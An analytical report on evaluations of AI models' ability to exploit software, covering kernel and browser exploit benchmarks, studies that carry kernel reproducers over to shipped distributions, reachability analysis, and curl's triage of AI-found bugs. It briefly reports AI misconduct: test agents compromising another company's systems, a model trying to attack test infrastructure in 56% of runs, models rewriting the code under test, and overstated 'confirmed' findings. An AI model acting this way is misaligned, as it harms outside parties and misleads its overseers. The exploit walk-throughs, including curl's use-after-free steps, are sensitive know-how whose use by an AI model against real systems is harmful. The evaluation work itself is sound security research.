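Both "600 crashes" and "ten hijacks" accurately describe the results of this experiment, but only the hijacks come close to an attack. All ten were in fully patched software, so the model was not relying on old bugs that the developers had already fixed. But a fully patched program can still lack mitigations, and Carlini and colleagues do not list which mitigations these targets had. OSS-Fuzz also tests its projects through harnesses, so a hijack there does not show that any application passes an attacker's data to the same code.

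### Operating systems with their defences on

Trials against complete operating systems come closer to a real attack. Carlini and colleagues write that the exploits in their post ran "on the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". The statement appears in their section on zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. Given the footnote, the statement cannot cover the Firefox runs. Even for an operating system, its meaning depends on which defences protect the code under attack.

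The clearest example is CVE-2026-4747, the 17-year-old overflow in FreeBSD's file-sharing server. The compiler added no stack canary to the vulnerable function, although an experienced reviewer would expect a canary to catch an overflow like this one. FreeBSD's developers build the kernel with a compiler option that adds canaries only to functions containing arrays of characters, and the buffer here is an array of integers. FreeBSD also loads its kernel at the same address every time, so the attacker doesn't have to find out where the kernel's code is. The remaining obstacle was an identifier that every request must carry, and the model got past it without logging in. This was easier on servers that also offer NFSv4, a newer version of the file-sharing protocol.

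Mythos Preview found the bug and wrote a complete exploit without human help after the initial prompt. An outside security company had also got Opus 4.6 to exploit the bug, but only with human guidance. Anthropic says anyone on the internet could use it to gain full control of a vulnerable server without an account. The Hacker News (2026) calls the bug's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database "more measured".

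Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged the overflow unexploitable from the source code alone, assuming that stack canaries protected it. The attempt to exploit it showed that this function had none. A list of a system's mitigations can therefore make a bug look less dangerous than it is, because a defence that protects most of a kernel may be missing from the vulnerable function.

Linux's defences held up better. Mythos Preview never got a remote exploit to work. It succeeded with nearly a dozen local exploits, all starting from an ordinary account on the machine. Each needed at least two bugs, one to read memory and locate the target and another to overwrite it, partly because Linux randomises memory addresses. Local attacks may be easier because a program on the machine can make many kinds of request to the kernel and observe the results, while a remote attacker can mostly only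 send packets.

Anthropic also gave the model a list of 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025, and the model picked 40 that looked exploitable. For each of the 40, it tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control, using additional bugs where necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded. This success rate is high, but it excludes the 60 vulnerabilities the model discarded, and nobody has shown that those are safe.

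Anthropic published the two exploits from this trial that need the network-administration permission, which ordinary accounts do not have by default. Both were also written for a specific kernel, and Carlini and colleagues expect that recompiling it with different settings would break them.

Anthropic says it has other exploits, just as complex, that work on unknown bugs and need no special permission. Because those bugs were still unpatched, it published only cryptographic hashes of the files. A hash lets readers confirm later that Anthropic had a particular file in April 2026, but it doesn't reveal what the file contains or which defences the exploit defeats.

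The browser results are similarly hard to examine. Carlini and colleagues report exploits for every major browser. In one case, they combined an exploit with a sandbox escape and an operating system bug to produce a web page that could write to the kernel of any visitor's machine. If the account is right, this attack defeated every layer that the Firefox trial had removed. But the model produced only the first stage by itself, and researchers then worked with it to make the attack more severe.

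Mythos Preview sometimes could not get past the defences at all. It found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate on a shared computer. A hostile customer's system could use the flaw to write outside its own memory and could easily crash the host, but the model could not turn the flaw into a working exploit.

### Tests that start partway through an attack

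A full attack on Firefox from a web page usually has at least two stages. The attacker first takes over a content process and then escapes from it into the parent process, which has far greater privileges. Anthropic's shell trial tested only the first stage. In Mozilla's sandbox tests, which cover the second, the attacker already controls a content process and the model has to escape from it.

Mozilla lets the model rewrite the parts of Firefox that run inside the sandbox so that it can test the sandbox directly, without having to find a new way into the content process each time. The rewritten code stands in for whatever a successful first-stage exploit would make the process do. Mozilla's bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reports, has similar rules.

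Some of Mozilla's published reports show how much a test can assume. In one, a compromised content process exploits a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events, to make the parent process use memory it has already freed. In another, a content process could send any image to the parent process for decoding. That would let an attacker escape the sandbox only if the image decoder also had an exploitable flaw, which the report calls hypothetical. Both bugs are worth fixing, but the image bug is further from being usable in an attack.

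Tests can also simulate the actions of a server or a user. To reproduce a memory leak, one test intercepted Firefox's network lookups and returned the answers that a malicious server might give. Another modified the browser's colour picker to act as if a user had chosen a colour. These substitutions are reasonable because attackers can run servers and users do choose colours. A test that gave the model control of the parent process would not demonstrate an exploit, because that control is what the attacker is trying to obtain.

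The model's failed attempts also gave Mozilla evidence that one of its defences worked. In JavaScript, objects inherit properties from shared objects called prototypes. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes in the parent process, and Mozilla responded by freezing those prototypes so that nothing could change them. Its engineers found many attempts at the same trick in the model's logs, and the change had stopped them all. Trials with the defences removed cannot provide this kind of evidence.

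A successful sandbox test shows only that the second stage, the sandbox escape, works. To attack a user, someone would also need a working first stage for the same version of Firefox, and both stages would have to succeed in the same attempt. If the first stage worked 70% of the time and the escape 50%, and the two were independent, the whole attack would work 35% of the time.

### The same bugs with defences off and on

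The trials so far used different bugs for different defences, so they cannot show how much the defences matter. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested the same bugs with defences removed and with defences in place. Their benchmark contains 898 vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed: 520 in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine of Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The team's academic members designed the benchmark, and colleagues at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped run some of the experiments.

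For each bug, the model gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the fault, but not the developers' fix. Within two hours, it must run code with privileges it should not have, and it proves success by retrieving a secret value. The researchers turn off the sanitizers, which would stop the program at the first memory error and make exploitation impossible.

They can also switch standard defences on and off:

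- Ordinary programs have stack canaries and randomised addresses.
- V8 has randomised addresses and the heap sandbox, which tries to confine any memory corruption to the area where JavaScript objects live.
- The Linux kernel has a randomised load address and restrictions on user namespaces. This Linux feature lets an ordinary account act as administrator inside a private environment, which exposes more of the kernel to attack.

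The main runs had these defences off. Wang and colleagues then switched them on and reran every task that a model had solved.

| Model | Ordinary programs, off → on | V8, off → on | Linux kernel, off → on | Total, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
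| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits, 82% of GPT-5.5's, 94% of GPT-5.4's and every exploit by the other four models. They therefore lowered scores and widened the relative gap between models. GPT-5.4 solved about a third as many tasks as Mythos Preview with the defences off, but only a fifteenth as many with them on. A trial without defences can make a model look much closer to the leaders than it would be against a protected system.

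The exploits that still worked with defences in place show where those defences are weak. Address randomisation works only as long as the attacker can neither guess nor discover the addresses. Some agents used existing techniques to get past it, either guessing a small unknown part of an address or using information that leaked from the system. In V8, some agents used known routes out of the heap sandbox.

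One of GPT-5.4's successes shows that an early judgement about a bug can mislead in either direction. The input that triggered this bug, in V8, crashed only a debug build, a version with extra checks that developers use for testing. In the release version it caused a harmless error message, so someone deciding which bugs to fix first might have set the bug aside. GPT-5.4 found a different way to trigger the fault in the release version and went on to run code of its choice. When Wang and colleagues turned the defences back on, the model could no longer do so.

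The 45 for Mythos Preview is probably too low. The researchers gave the model one attempt per task and reran only the tasks it had solved, so a bug it missed the first time could not be counted. Mythos Preview also kept finding new exploits throughout when they extended the time limit from two hours to six, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving within the first half-hour.

The benchmark cannot measure what share of exploitable bugs a model can exploit, because nobody knows how many of its 898 bugs are exploitable. Mythos Preview exploited 157, or 17.5% of the total. If only half of the bugs were exploitable, those 157 would be 35% of the exploitable ones.

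Models also reached the secret value in ways the researchers had not intended. Mythos Preview retrieved it in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it did not use the assigned bug, often because it had found a better flaw nearby. Wang and colleagues used two AI judges to identify these cases and excluded them from the main score. On 58 runs that humans also reviewed, one judge agreed with the reviewers every time and the other agreed on 56. Excluding the 69 tasks is right for deciding whether a particular bug is exploitable. But an attacker would not care which bug worked, so 226 is the better measure of the danger to these programs with the defences off.

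The scores also depend on access that the public does not have. The researchers ran their tests under special programmes that switch off the companies' safety filters. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 failed every time under the standard prompt.

### V8 with its heap sandbox on

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, kept the defences on throughout. They tested models on 41 known V8 bugs, using release builds with the heap sandbox enabled, as it is in Chrome. They gave the model both the faulty code and the developers' fix, which puts it in the position of an attacker who studies a security update and targets people who have not installed it yet.

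Most trials record only success or failure. ExploitBench has 16 checks that show how far a model got, from running the faulty line of code to running code of its own. The next table shows, for each of four of the nine models, how many of the 41 bugs it took to each stage in at least one of three runs.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
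| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the heap sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Got information or control outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview triggered 37 bugs and GPT-5.5 triggered 27, so the gap would have seemed moderate if the trial had stopped there. The large difference appears at the heap sandbox. GPT-5.5 did get as far as running its own code on one bug when it used Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, instead of the researchers' standard setup. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, credit Mythos Preview with 21 bugs, while Lee and Brumley give 18. The higher figure includes a second set of runs, in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or to finish in time.

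To guard against false passes, Lee and Brumley's checker runs every test three times, each with a different memory layout, and an exploit must work in all three. This caught 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, which might have worked once but would have failed when the layout changed. The model also cannot alter the copy of V8 that decides the result.

With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 V8 bugs (44%) in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. ExploitBench supplied the fix, allowed three runs and used bugs for which Google offers $10,000 to the first person with a working exploit. ExploitGym withheld the fix, reran only the 38 bugs that the model had already exploited, and included many crashes found by fuzzers, which are often harder to exploit. Neither percentage is the chance that Mythos Preview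 could exploit a randomly chosen V8 bug.

Even ExploitBench leaves out an important defence, the browser's process sandbox. Both benchmarks run V8 in a standalone shell, so the model has no process sandbox to escape after the heap sandbox. Cheng and colleagues compare running code in V8 to taking over one browser tab. Lee and Brumley warn against treating their scores as the success rate of real attacks. They did not test whether an exploit would work on a slightly different version of the browser, evade security software or keep access to the machine afterwards.

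### Newer models and harder targets

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench by September 2026. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have learned about the bugs in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed between June and August 2026. According to noze's article *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%. Sol had scored 78.5% on the original benchmark.

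Prior knowledge may explain part of these drops, but the newer bugs may also have been harder, and 20 is a small sample. The 39% is still impressive. During the test, Astra found two previously unknown V8 flaws and used them in an exploit.

noze also gives an ExploitGym score of 42.4% for Astra, compared with 30.3% for Sol. Mythos Preview's 157 exploits amounted to 17.5%. ExploitGym's main runs have the defences off, so unless OpenAI changed that setting, the increase shows better exploitation of unprotected software and says little about how many of Astra's exploits would survive the defences.

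More capable models also make it harder to run a valid trial. OpenAI says that agents running ExploitGym compromised another company's systems. It later built a simulation to see whether models would attack the test's infrastructure when a task was too hard. Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra did not try in any.

OpenAI also had experts direct Astra against targets with their defences in place. In one test, the model built an attack that started from an HTML file opened in a hardened browser, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In another, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. These attacks include the stages that the Firefox shell trial and both benchmarks leave out.

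*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reaches a more cautious conclusion than OpenAI's. Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Irregular and OpenAI may have used different targets, or given the model different amounts of time and expert help. Irregular's results suggest that Astra cannot be relied on to break every well-defended system, though they do not disprove OpenAI's successes.

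## Studies that carry reproducers over to shipped software

Most of the exploit trials used software researchers had built for the test. The copy people install may contain different code, use different settings and share the machine with other programs, and any of these differences can stop a reproducer from working. Research on the Linux kernel has measured how often that happens. Research on software libraries covers a related problem, in which an application includes a library with a known flaw but never runs the faulty code.

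### Linux kernel bugs on real distributions

Kernel developers make their changes in the main development version, called upstream. Most people run a distribution such as Ubuntu or Fedora, whose makers start from an older version, choose which features to include and add selected fixes. Google's syzbot fuzzes the kernel continuously, mostly upstream. To cover as much code as possible, it enables the most commonly used features, adds sanitizers and runs every test as root.

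In *SyzBridge*, Zou, Hao and colleagues (2024) took 230 memory errors that syzbot had found between 2020 and 2022 and ran their reproducers on 43 releases of Ubuntu, Fedora, Debian and SUSE. For each bug, they left out releases that already had the fix or were no longer supported when syzbot found it. That left 8,032 pairs of bug and release. Each attempt had a ten-minute limit.

On average, the unchanged reproducers triggered 19.1% of the bugs on a given distribution when run as root, and 0.9% when run as an ordinary user. The second figure matters more for security, because the kernel's threat model excludes anything root does. Both figures are on the high side, because a bug counted as triggered on Ubuntu if it appeared on any one Ubuntu release.

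To find out why so many reproducers failed, the researchers picked 50 bugs at random from those that had failed or had worked only as root. They tried each on one release per distribution, which made 200 pairs:

- In 120 pairs, the distribution did not contain the change that had introduced the bug.
- In 41, it contained that change but had left out other code the bug needed.
- In 20, the bug was present, but something about the running system got in the way.
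- In 1, the distribution's code had an extra check, so the reproducer needed a different constant.
- In 18, the reproducer worked, but only as root.

No change to the reproducer could have helped in the first two groups, which make up 161 of the 200 pairs. A change might have helped for the 20 pairs in the third group, because the distribution did have the bug.

Background programs caused 13 of those 20 failures. Some bugs are race conditions, which depend on timing. On syzbot's nearly idle test machine, a reproducer may trigger such a bug on the first try, so syzbot doesn't mark the reproducer as needing to be repeated. On a normal Ubuntu system, with dozens of services running, a single try almost always fails. For one such bug, repeating the reproducer in a loop triggered the fault in less than a second.

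Missing modules contributed to 10 of the failures. Distributions store many kernel features as separate modules and load them only when needed, whereas syzbot builds them into the kernel. One reproducer did nothing on Ubuntu because the networking module xfrm_user was not loaded. The usual command for loading a module requires root, but the kernel also loads some modules automatically when a program tries to use a feature they provide. Any user can get xfrm_user loaded this way by opening a particular type of network socket.

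### What adaptation changed

The researchers built SyzBridge to make such repairs automatically. It records which kernel functions a reproducer runs upstream and on the distribution, finds where the two records diverge, and identifies the missing module. It then looks for a way to load that module without root. If the kernel also requires administrator rights, SyzBridge gets them by running the reproducer inside a user namespace.

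The table gives the number of the 230 bugs that each distribution reproduced before and after these repairs.

| Distribution | As root, unchanged → adapted | Ordinary account, unchanged → adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 55 → 86 | 2 → 27 |
| Fedora | 58 → 77 | 3 → 46 |
| Debian | 33 → 63 | 2 → 21 |
| SUSE | 29 → 57 | 1 → 18 |

The average rose to about 31% for root and from 0.9% to about 12% for ordinary accounts. Testing only the unchanged reproducers would therefore have missed more than 90% of the bugs that an ordinary user could trigger.

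SyzBridge lowered the privileges a reproducer needs in 104 cases, counting each distribution separately, and used a user namespace in 103 of them. A distribution that restricts user namespaces, as the defended kernels in ExploitGym do, would stop many of these reproducers from working for ordinary accounts.

The test kernels also differed from those that distributions ship. Zou, Hao and colleagues recompiled them with a sanitizer and some debugging options, because many memory errors would otherwise have gone unnoticed. They kept the distribution's other settings.

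The researchers checked 40 pairs in which even the adapted reproducer had failed, and in 36 of them the distribution did not have the bug. The bug was present in the other four. Two of those failures came from incomplete records of the reproducer's run, and two involved races that needed more than ten minutes to trigger. One race succeeded within an hour and the other after 23 hours.

### How the first report of a fault can hide a worse effect

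A reproducer can also understate how dangerous a bug is. syzbot names each bug after the first error that the kernel or a sanitizer detects. *SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2022) re-examined 1,170 kernel bugs whose first error looked minor, such as a warning or a read of the wrong memory, and found that 183 (15.6%) could also have a high-risk effect. Most of these could let an attacker write to memory, and 42 could let an attacker choose which code the kernel runs next.

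Fuzzers stop at the first error, so they don't show the later ones. They are built to find new bugs, and what a program does after its memory is corrupted is of little help in finding the cause.

One of the bugs was in code that frees a list of network filters. The loop ran past the end of the list, so the kernel read a pointer from the memory that came next, and syzbot reported an out-of-bounds read. Even without the sanitizer, the kernel would almost always have crashed a few lines later, because the pointer was garbage. But an attacker can fill the neighbouring memory with chosen data, so that the pointer points to valid memory. The kernel then writes a zero to an address the attacker chooses, and soon afterwards calls a function whose address the attacker also controls. Nobody seems to have noticed at the time that the bug could be exploited this way. It never received a CVE, and developers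 took almost four months to fix it.

A bug can also have worse effects in code that the reproducer never runs. In another case, one system call freed an object too early and the next read from it, which produced the report. A different system call would have used the same freed object to decide which function to call.

SyzScope looks for such effects in three steps:

1. It fuzzes variations of the reproducer and lets the kernel carry on after an error where it can.
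2. It traces through the source code where data from the corrupted memory could end up.
3. It treats that memory as a set of unknown values and calculates whether any values would lead the kernel to a dangerous operation.

The last step assumes that an attacker can fill the memory with whatever data is needed. A real exploit would also have to arrange memory reliably and get past the kernel's defences, so Zou, Li and colleagues do not claim that all 183 bugs are exploitable. They wrote demonstrations for three of the bugs, and each took control of what the kernel ran.

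The first label was still informative. Of the 287 bugs that first appeared as bad reads, 137 (48%) turned out to have a high-risk effect, compared with 46 of the 883 (5%) that first appeared as warnings or other kinds of crash. But those 46 bugs are too many to ignore. The project's web page, *Revealing High-Risk Security Impacts of Fuzzer-Exposed Bugs*, lists eight bugs that later received CVEs, two of which had first appeared as warnings.

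A misleading label can delay the fix for users. syzbot found a bug that let attackers take full control of most Android phones, and upstream developers fixed it in 52 days. According to Zou, Li and colleagues, the fix took more than a year to reach Android because nobody had recognised the danger. Google recognised it only after attackers had started using the bug.

SyzBridge then tested SyzScope's 183 bugs on four distributions. The original reproducers triggered only 39 of them on at least one distribution, and only 2 from an ordinary account. SyzBridge next added the bugs that syzbot had labelled as bad writes from the start, for a total of 282, and adapted the reproducers. With these changes, an ordinary user could trigger 53 of the bugs on at least one distribution. SyzBridge picked five of the 53 that had no known exploit and exploited all five. One exploit defeated every kernel mitigation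 on the latest Ubuntu, while the other four ran with address randomisation and two other defences switched off.

### Vulnerable libraries that applications never call

A typical application includes dozens of libraries, many of them brought in by other libraries. Security scanners compare library names and versions with a list of known vulnerabilities and raise an alert for every match. Many alerts are false because the application never uses the faulty part of the library. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that a manual review of 113 scanner alerts in four code repositories confirmed only nine.

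Reachability analysis is meant to remove the false alerts. The tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and searches it for a route from the application to the faulty function. If there is no route, the tool drops the alert.

Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, analyzed 3 million package versions from Maven, the main library collection for Java. About 1.1 million depended on a vulnerable package, directly or through other packages, but only 1.2% of those could reach the vulnerable code. Counting only the versions that could reach it also changed which vulnerabilities looked most important. A flaw in the networking library Netty appeared to affect 142,177 package versions, but only 90 could reach it. A flaw in the XML library dom4j appeared to affect fewer, 47,820, but 1,438 could reach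 it.

Pu, Ying and Gu (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, found a much higher share of real routes in npm, the JavaScript package collection. They traced 27 vulnerabilities through more than 34 million package versions. Of the apparent effects, 68.28% had no route to the faulty code and nearly 32% did, compared with 1.2% in Maven. The studies used different languages, vulnerabilities and tools, so neither percentage should be treated as a general rule.

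### Why call graphs invent routes and miss them

*What's in a Package?* (2024) notes that call graphs can include calls that never happen and miss calls that do.

The first kind often arises when the code alone doesn't determine which function it will call. Suppose an application calls "read" on a document, and the library has separate "read" functions for XML, PDF and spreadsheet files. A tool designed not to miss possible calls draws a line to all three. If only the PDF function is faulty and the application only ever opens spreadsheets, the graph still has a route from the application to the faulty function. Call graphs also usually leave out conditions, such as the length check in the decoding function example.

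The second kind arises when a program decides at runtime which function to call. It might read the function's name from a settings file, or keep several functions in a list and call each in turn. The function's name then never appears where the call happens, so a simple tool draws no line.

*Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) found that more precise methods of building call graphs, which aim to remove only impossible calls, also removed calls that really happen.

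A call missing from a call graph can make every function beyond it look unreachable. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) tested this by running two Python programs and recording which functions ran. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, a call graph from the analysis tool Joern marked 123 of 134 functions as unreachable, yet 113 of the 123 ran. In Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains, 19 of the 24 functions marked unreachable ran. Restoring four missing calls in asciinema's graph would have made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

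The researchers chose these two programs because Joern's graph differed from a hand-drawn one, so the error rates are probably unusually high. The hand-drawn graph was also unreliable. Both graphs marked 66 of asciinema's functions as unreachable, but 57 of those ran. A security scanner had also flagged five possible flaws in functions that Joern marked as unreachable, and all five functions ran.

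### Language models as judges of reachability

Language models can account for conditions and settings that a call graph omits. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 75 cases, each with a project's source code and the CVE number of a flaw in one of its libraries. The agents had to decide whether the flaw affected the project. Human reviewers had judged that it did in 22 cases and did not in the other 53.

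The next table converts the published rates into numbers of cases. The figures for the two models are averages over three runs.

| Tool | Affected cases missed, of 22 | False alarms, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6 |
| OSV-Scanner (matches versions) | 5 | 45 |
| Trivy (matches versions) | 9 | 37 |

Both models raised far fewer false alarms than the scanners. GPT-5.5 still missed more than a quarter of the affected cases, which is a serious weakness in a tool people would use to decide which alerts to ignore. Reachability analysis helped much less. On the 30 Go cases, OSV-Scanner's reachability mode cut its false alarms from 22 to 15 but made it miss one of the seven affected cases.

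These error rates measure disagreement with human reviewers, who read the code and assumed default settings. No one tested the reviewers' judgments by attacking the projects. When five reviewers first labelled the same 15 cases independently, their agreement was good but far from perfect (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement).

*FIKA* (Gamage, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) runs the code instead of relying on anyone's judgement. Its tool uses a language model to write a short program meant to start from one of a project's public functions and reach a particular library call. The tool accepts the program only if the call runs. It also rejects programs that replace parts of the project, because models sometimes rewrote the code they were supposed to run.

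In eight Java projects, the tool reached 609 of the 1,465 library calls that the projects' own tests had not covered. Those 609 calls can run, though not necessarily with data from an attacker. The tool did not determine whether the other 856 can run.

### Applying these results to bugs found by AI

syzbot is a conventional fuzzer, so the kernel studies measured bugs that no language model had found. The causes of failure still apply to AI findings, because most of them are properties of the software. If Ubuntu leaves out the faulty function, no reproducer will work there, whoever wrote it. Similarly, a sanitizer reports the first bad access whether a fuzzer or a model supplied the input. An agent whose checker accepts any crash has no reason to look for a worse effect.

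These percentages do not carry over to bugs found by AI agents. syzbot tests an upstream kernel as root, so it collects many bugs that an ordinary Ubuntu user could never trigger. An AI developer can give an agent an ordinary account on a current Ubuntu release and accept only findings that work there. Those findings would already have passed the test that 99% of syzbot's unchanged reproducers failed. An agent that works only through test harnesses might do worse than syzbot, because the harness itself could cause some of its crashes.

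Because of AI, a failed reproducer is also weaker evidence that a bug can't be exploited than it was when the SyzBridge study appeared. SyzBridge applies a fixed set of repairs, whereas a capable AI agent can read the kernel's source, work out why an attempt failed and try something else. Claude Mythos Preview has written Linux exploits that start from an ordinary account, which is harder than getting an existing reproducer to run.

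The limits of call graphs matter most for AI systems that filter candidates before testing them. If the graph in a system like *Antiproof* lacks a call on the path to a flaw, the system discards that candidate without trying to exploit it, so the flaw never appears among the failed proofs. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried changing "unreachable" to "unknown" wherever the graph looked incomplete. This corrected 62 of the 113 functions that the graph had wrongly ruled out in asciinema, but none of the five that contained possible security flaws.

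## What curl's triage record shows

Tests can show that a bug occurs in the software people use, but the software's maintainers decide whether to treat it as a vulnerability. One of the most detailed public records of such decisions about AI findings comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Most people who rely on curl use it unseen, through applications that include its library, libcurl. Daniel Stenberg, who has led the project since the 1990s, estimates that libcurl has about thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and medical devices.

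The project's security team, which had seven members according to a 2026 presentation by Stenberg, decides whether each report describes a vulnerability, "just a bug" (a real fault that does not matter for security) or no fault at all. It rates vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical. curl issues its own CVEs, so a curl CVE normally means the team accepted the finding. Stenberg publishes frequent counts, and the project makes every report public, including those it rejects, after dealing with it.

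### From invented reports to accurate ones

The curl project used to pay rewards for vulnerability reports, and language models had made it easy to write a convincing report without finding anything. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one that blamed a nonexistent function, included a made-up debugger session and claimed a crash that never happened. The team had to investigate each such report before rejecting it. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

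Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had been practically gone since the spring, but the total number of reports kept growing. By late May the team was receiving more than one a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Many reports now came with good reproducers, which *ignore the slop* says used to be hard to make but now took "just a prompt or two". It adds that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent.

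Accurate reports often did not describe vulnerabilities. In one April week the team received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Several of the other recent reports had exposed unclear documentation. A week later, *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* records that Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was just a bug.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Mythos

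By May 2026, the AI tools AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already examined curl's code. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) credits them with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted but never received access, so someone who had the model scanned curl for him. The report arrived on 6 May and covered 178,000 lines of code.

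The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the security team accepted one as a low-severity CVE and classed another as just a bug. The other three were false positives because they described limitations that curl's documentation already explained.

"Confirmed" meant only that the model had checked its own reading of the code. According to the report's note on its method, several copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session then inspected the source again for each candidate. The note doesn't describe any test that ran the code. Scripts that reproduced the findings would probably not have caught the three false positives either, because a script can trigger behaviour that curl's documentation describes every time without showing that anything is wrong.

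The model did better at finding ordinary bugs. Its report described about twenty, which Stenberg said included "barely any false positives", and the team began fixing those it agreed with. The scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

Other researchers kept finding vulnerabilities. According to AISLE (2026), a security company that sells AI code audits, the next release, in June, came with 18 CVEs, a record for curl at the time. AISLE had found six of them, including the oldest security issue ever reported in curl. Researchers may have reported some of the 18 to the team before the Mythos scan, but the total shows that one scan can reveal little about how many flaws remain.

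### Empty lists in August

The security team accepted no vulnerability reports in July so its members could rest. On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system on the code. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026) says that the company submitted 29 reports and that the curl team accepted six as vulnerabilities within days. All six were low severity.

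Fort, who works for AISLE, says that the vulnerabilities left in curl tend to occur in narrow configurations. The titles of the six fit that description. Three mention OpenSSL or wolfSSL, two of the encryption libraries that curl can use, so those vulnerabilities probably do not affect copies of curl built with a different library.

Fort presents the result as a six-to-zero win over Anthropic and OpenAI. The comparison's one strength is that Stenberg announced the empty lists before anyone knew what AISLE would find. But Fort does not say how much computing time each system had or what instructions it received, so the result cannot show whether AISLE's system was better or searched for longer.

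The six were also only the first to pass review. By mid-October, AISLE said a single audit of curl had led to 24 CVEs, 18 of them published with that month's release, and Stenberg put the company's total over about a year at 35. An empty list therefore shows only that one system, used in one way, has stopped finding flaws.

### A serious flaw with a working reproducer

On 15 September, three weeks after Mythos found nothing, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. She had used OSS Scanner, Anthropic's new service for scanning important open-source projects. Stenberg did not know which model the service runs on, so the find could be due to a newer model or to a better way of using Mythos.

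The flaw, CVE-2026-92392, is a use-after-free, meaning that curl keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. Stenberg explains how an attack would work:

1. Someone uploads a file to a server that the attacker controls.
2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer. curl shuts the transfer down but keeps a pointer to the record it used to manage it.
3. The application releases that record and starts cleaning up its connections.
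4. During the clean-up, curl sends the server a request that reveals some of its own memory addresses, which defeats address randomisation.
5. curl downloads the server's next message into the memory that used to hold the record.
6. curl follows the old pointer, reads part of the message as the address of a function, and runs whatever is there.

Anthropic supplied a Docker image, a packaged copy of a complete software setup, that anyone can use to reproduce the flaw. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. The team rated the flaw high severity, a rating it had given only two other CVEs since 2021.

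The team treated the flaw as urgent but did not rate it critical, because it considered the attack extremely difficult outside the test setup. The upload must be about 135 kilobytes, and the attacker has only about 23 bytes for the payload. curl must also allocate memory in a particular order, which varies with the Linux distribution, the C library, the file of trusted certificates and the application using libcurl. A Docker image keeps most of these the same on every run, whereas an attacker would have to guess them for each victim. Stenberg expects most real attempts to cause only a crash, but this is an expert's estimate, since his post describes no trials on other systems.

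### What curl does not count as a vulnerability

Most of the findings that the team turns down are genuine faults that fall outside its definition of a vulnerability. curl's disclosure policy contains a long list of problems that it usually does not treat as security issues. Three of them show how a reproducible finding can fail to qualify:

- **Misuse of the library.** If a fault appears only when an application calls libcurl in a way the documentation does not support, the application is at fault. Many of the false crashes in the harness studies would fail this test.
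- **Crashes caused by a malicious server.** A hostile server can already disrupt a program by stalling or by sending enormous amounts of data, and the project expects applications to cope with an ordinary crash.
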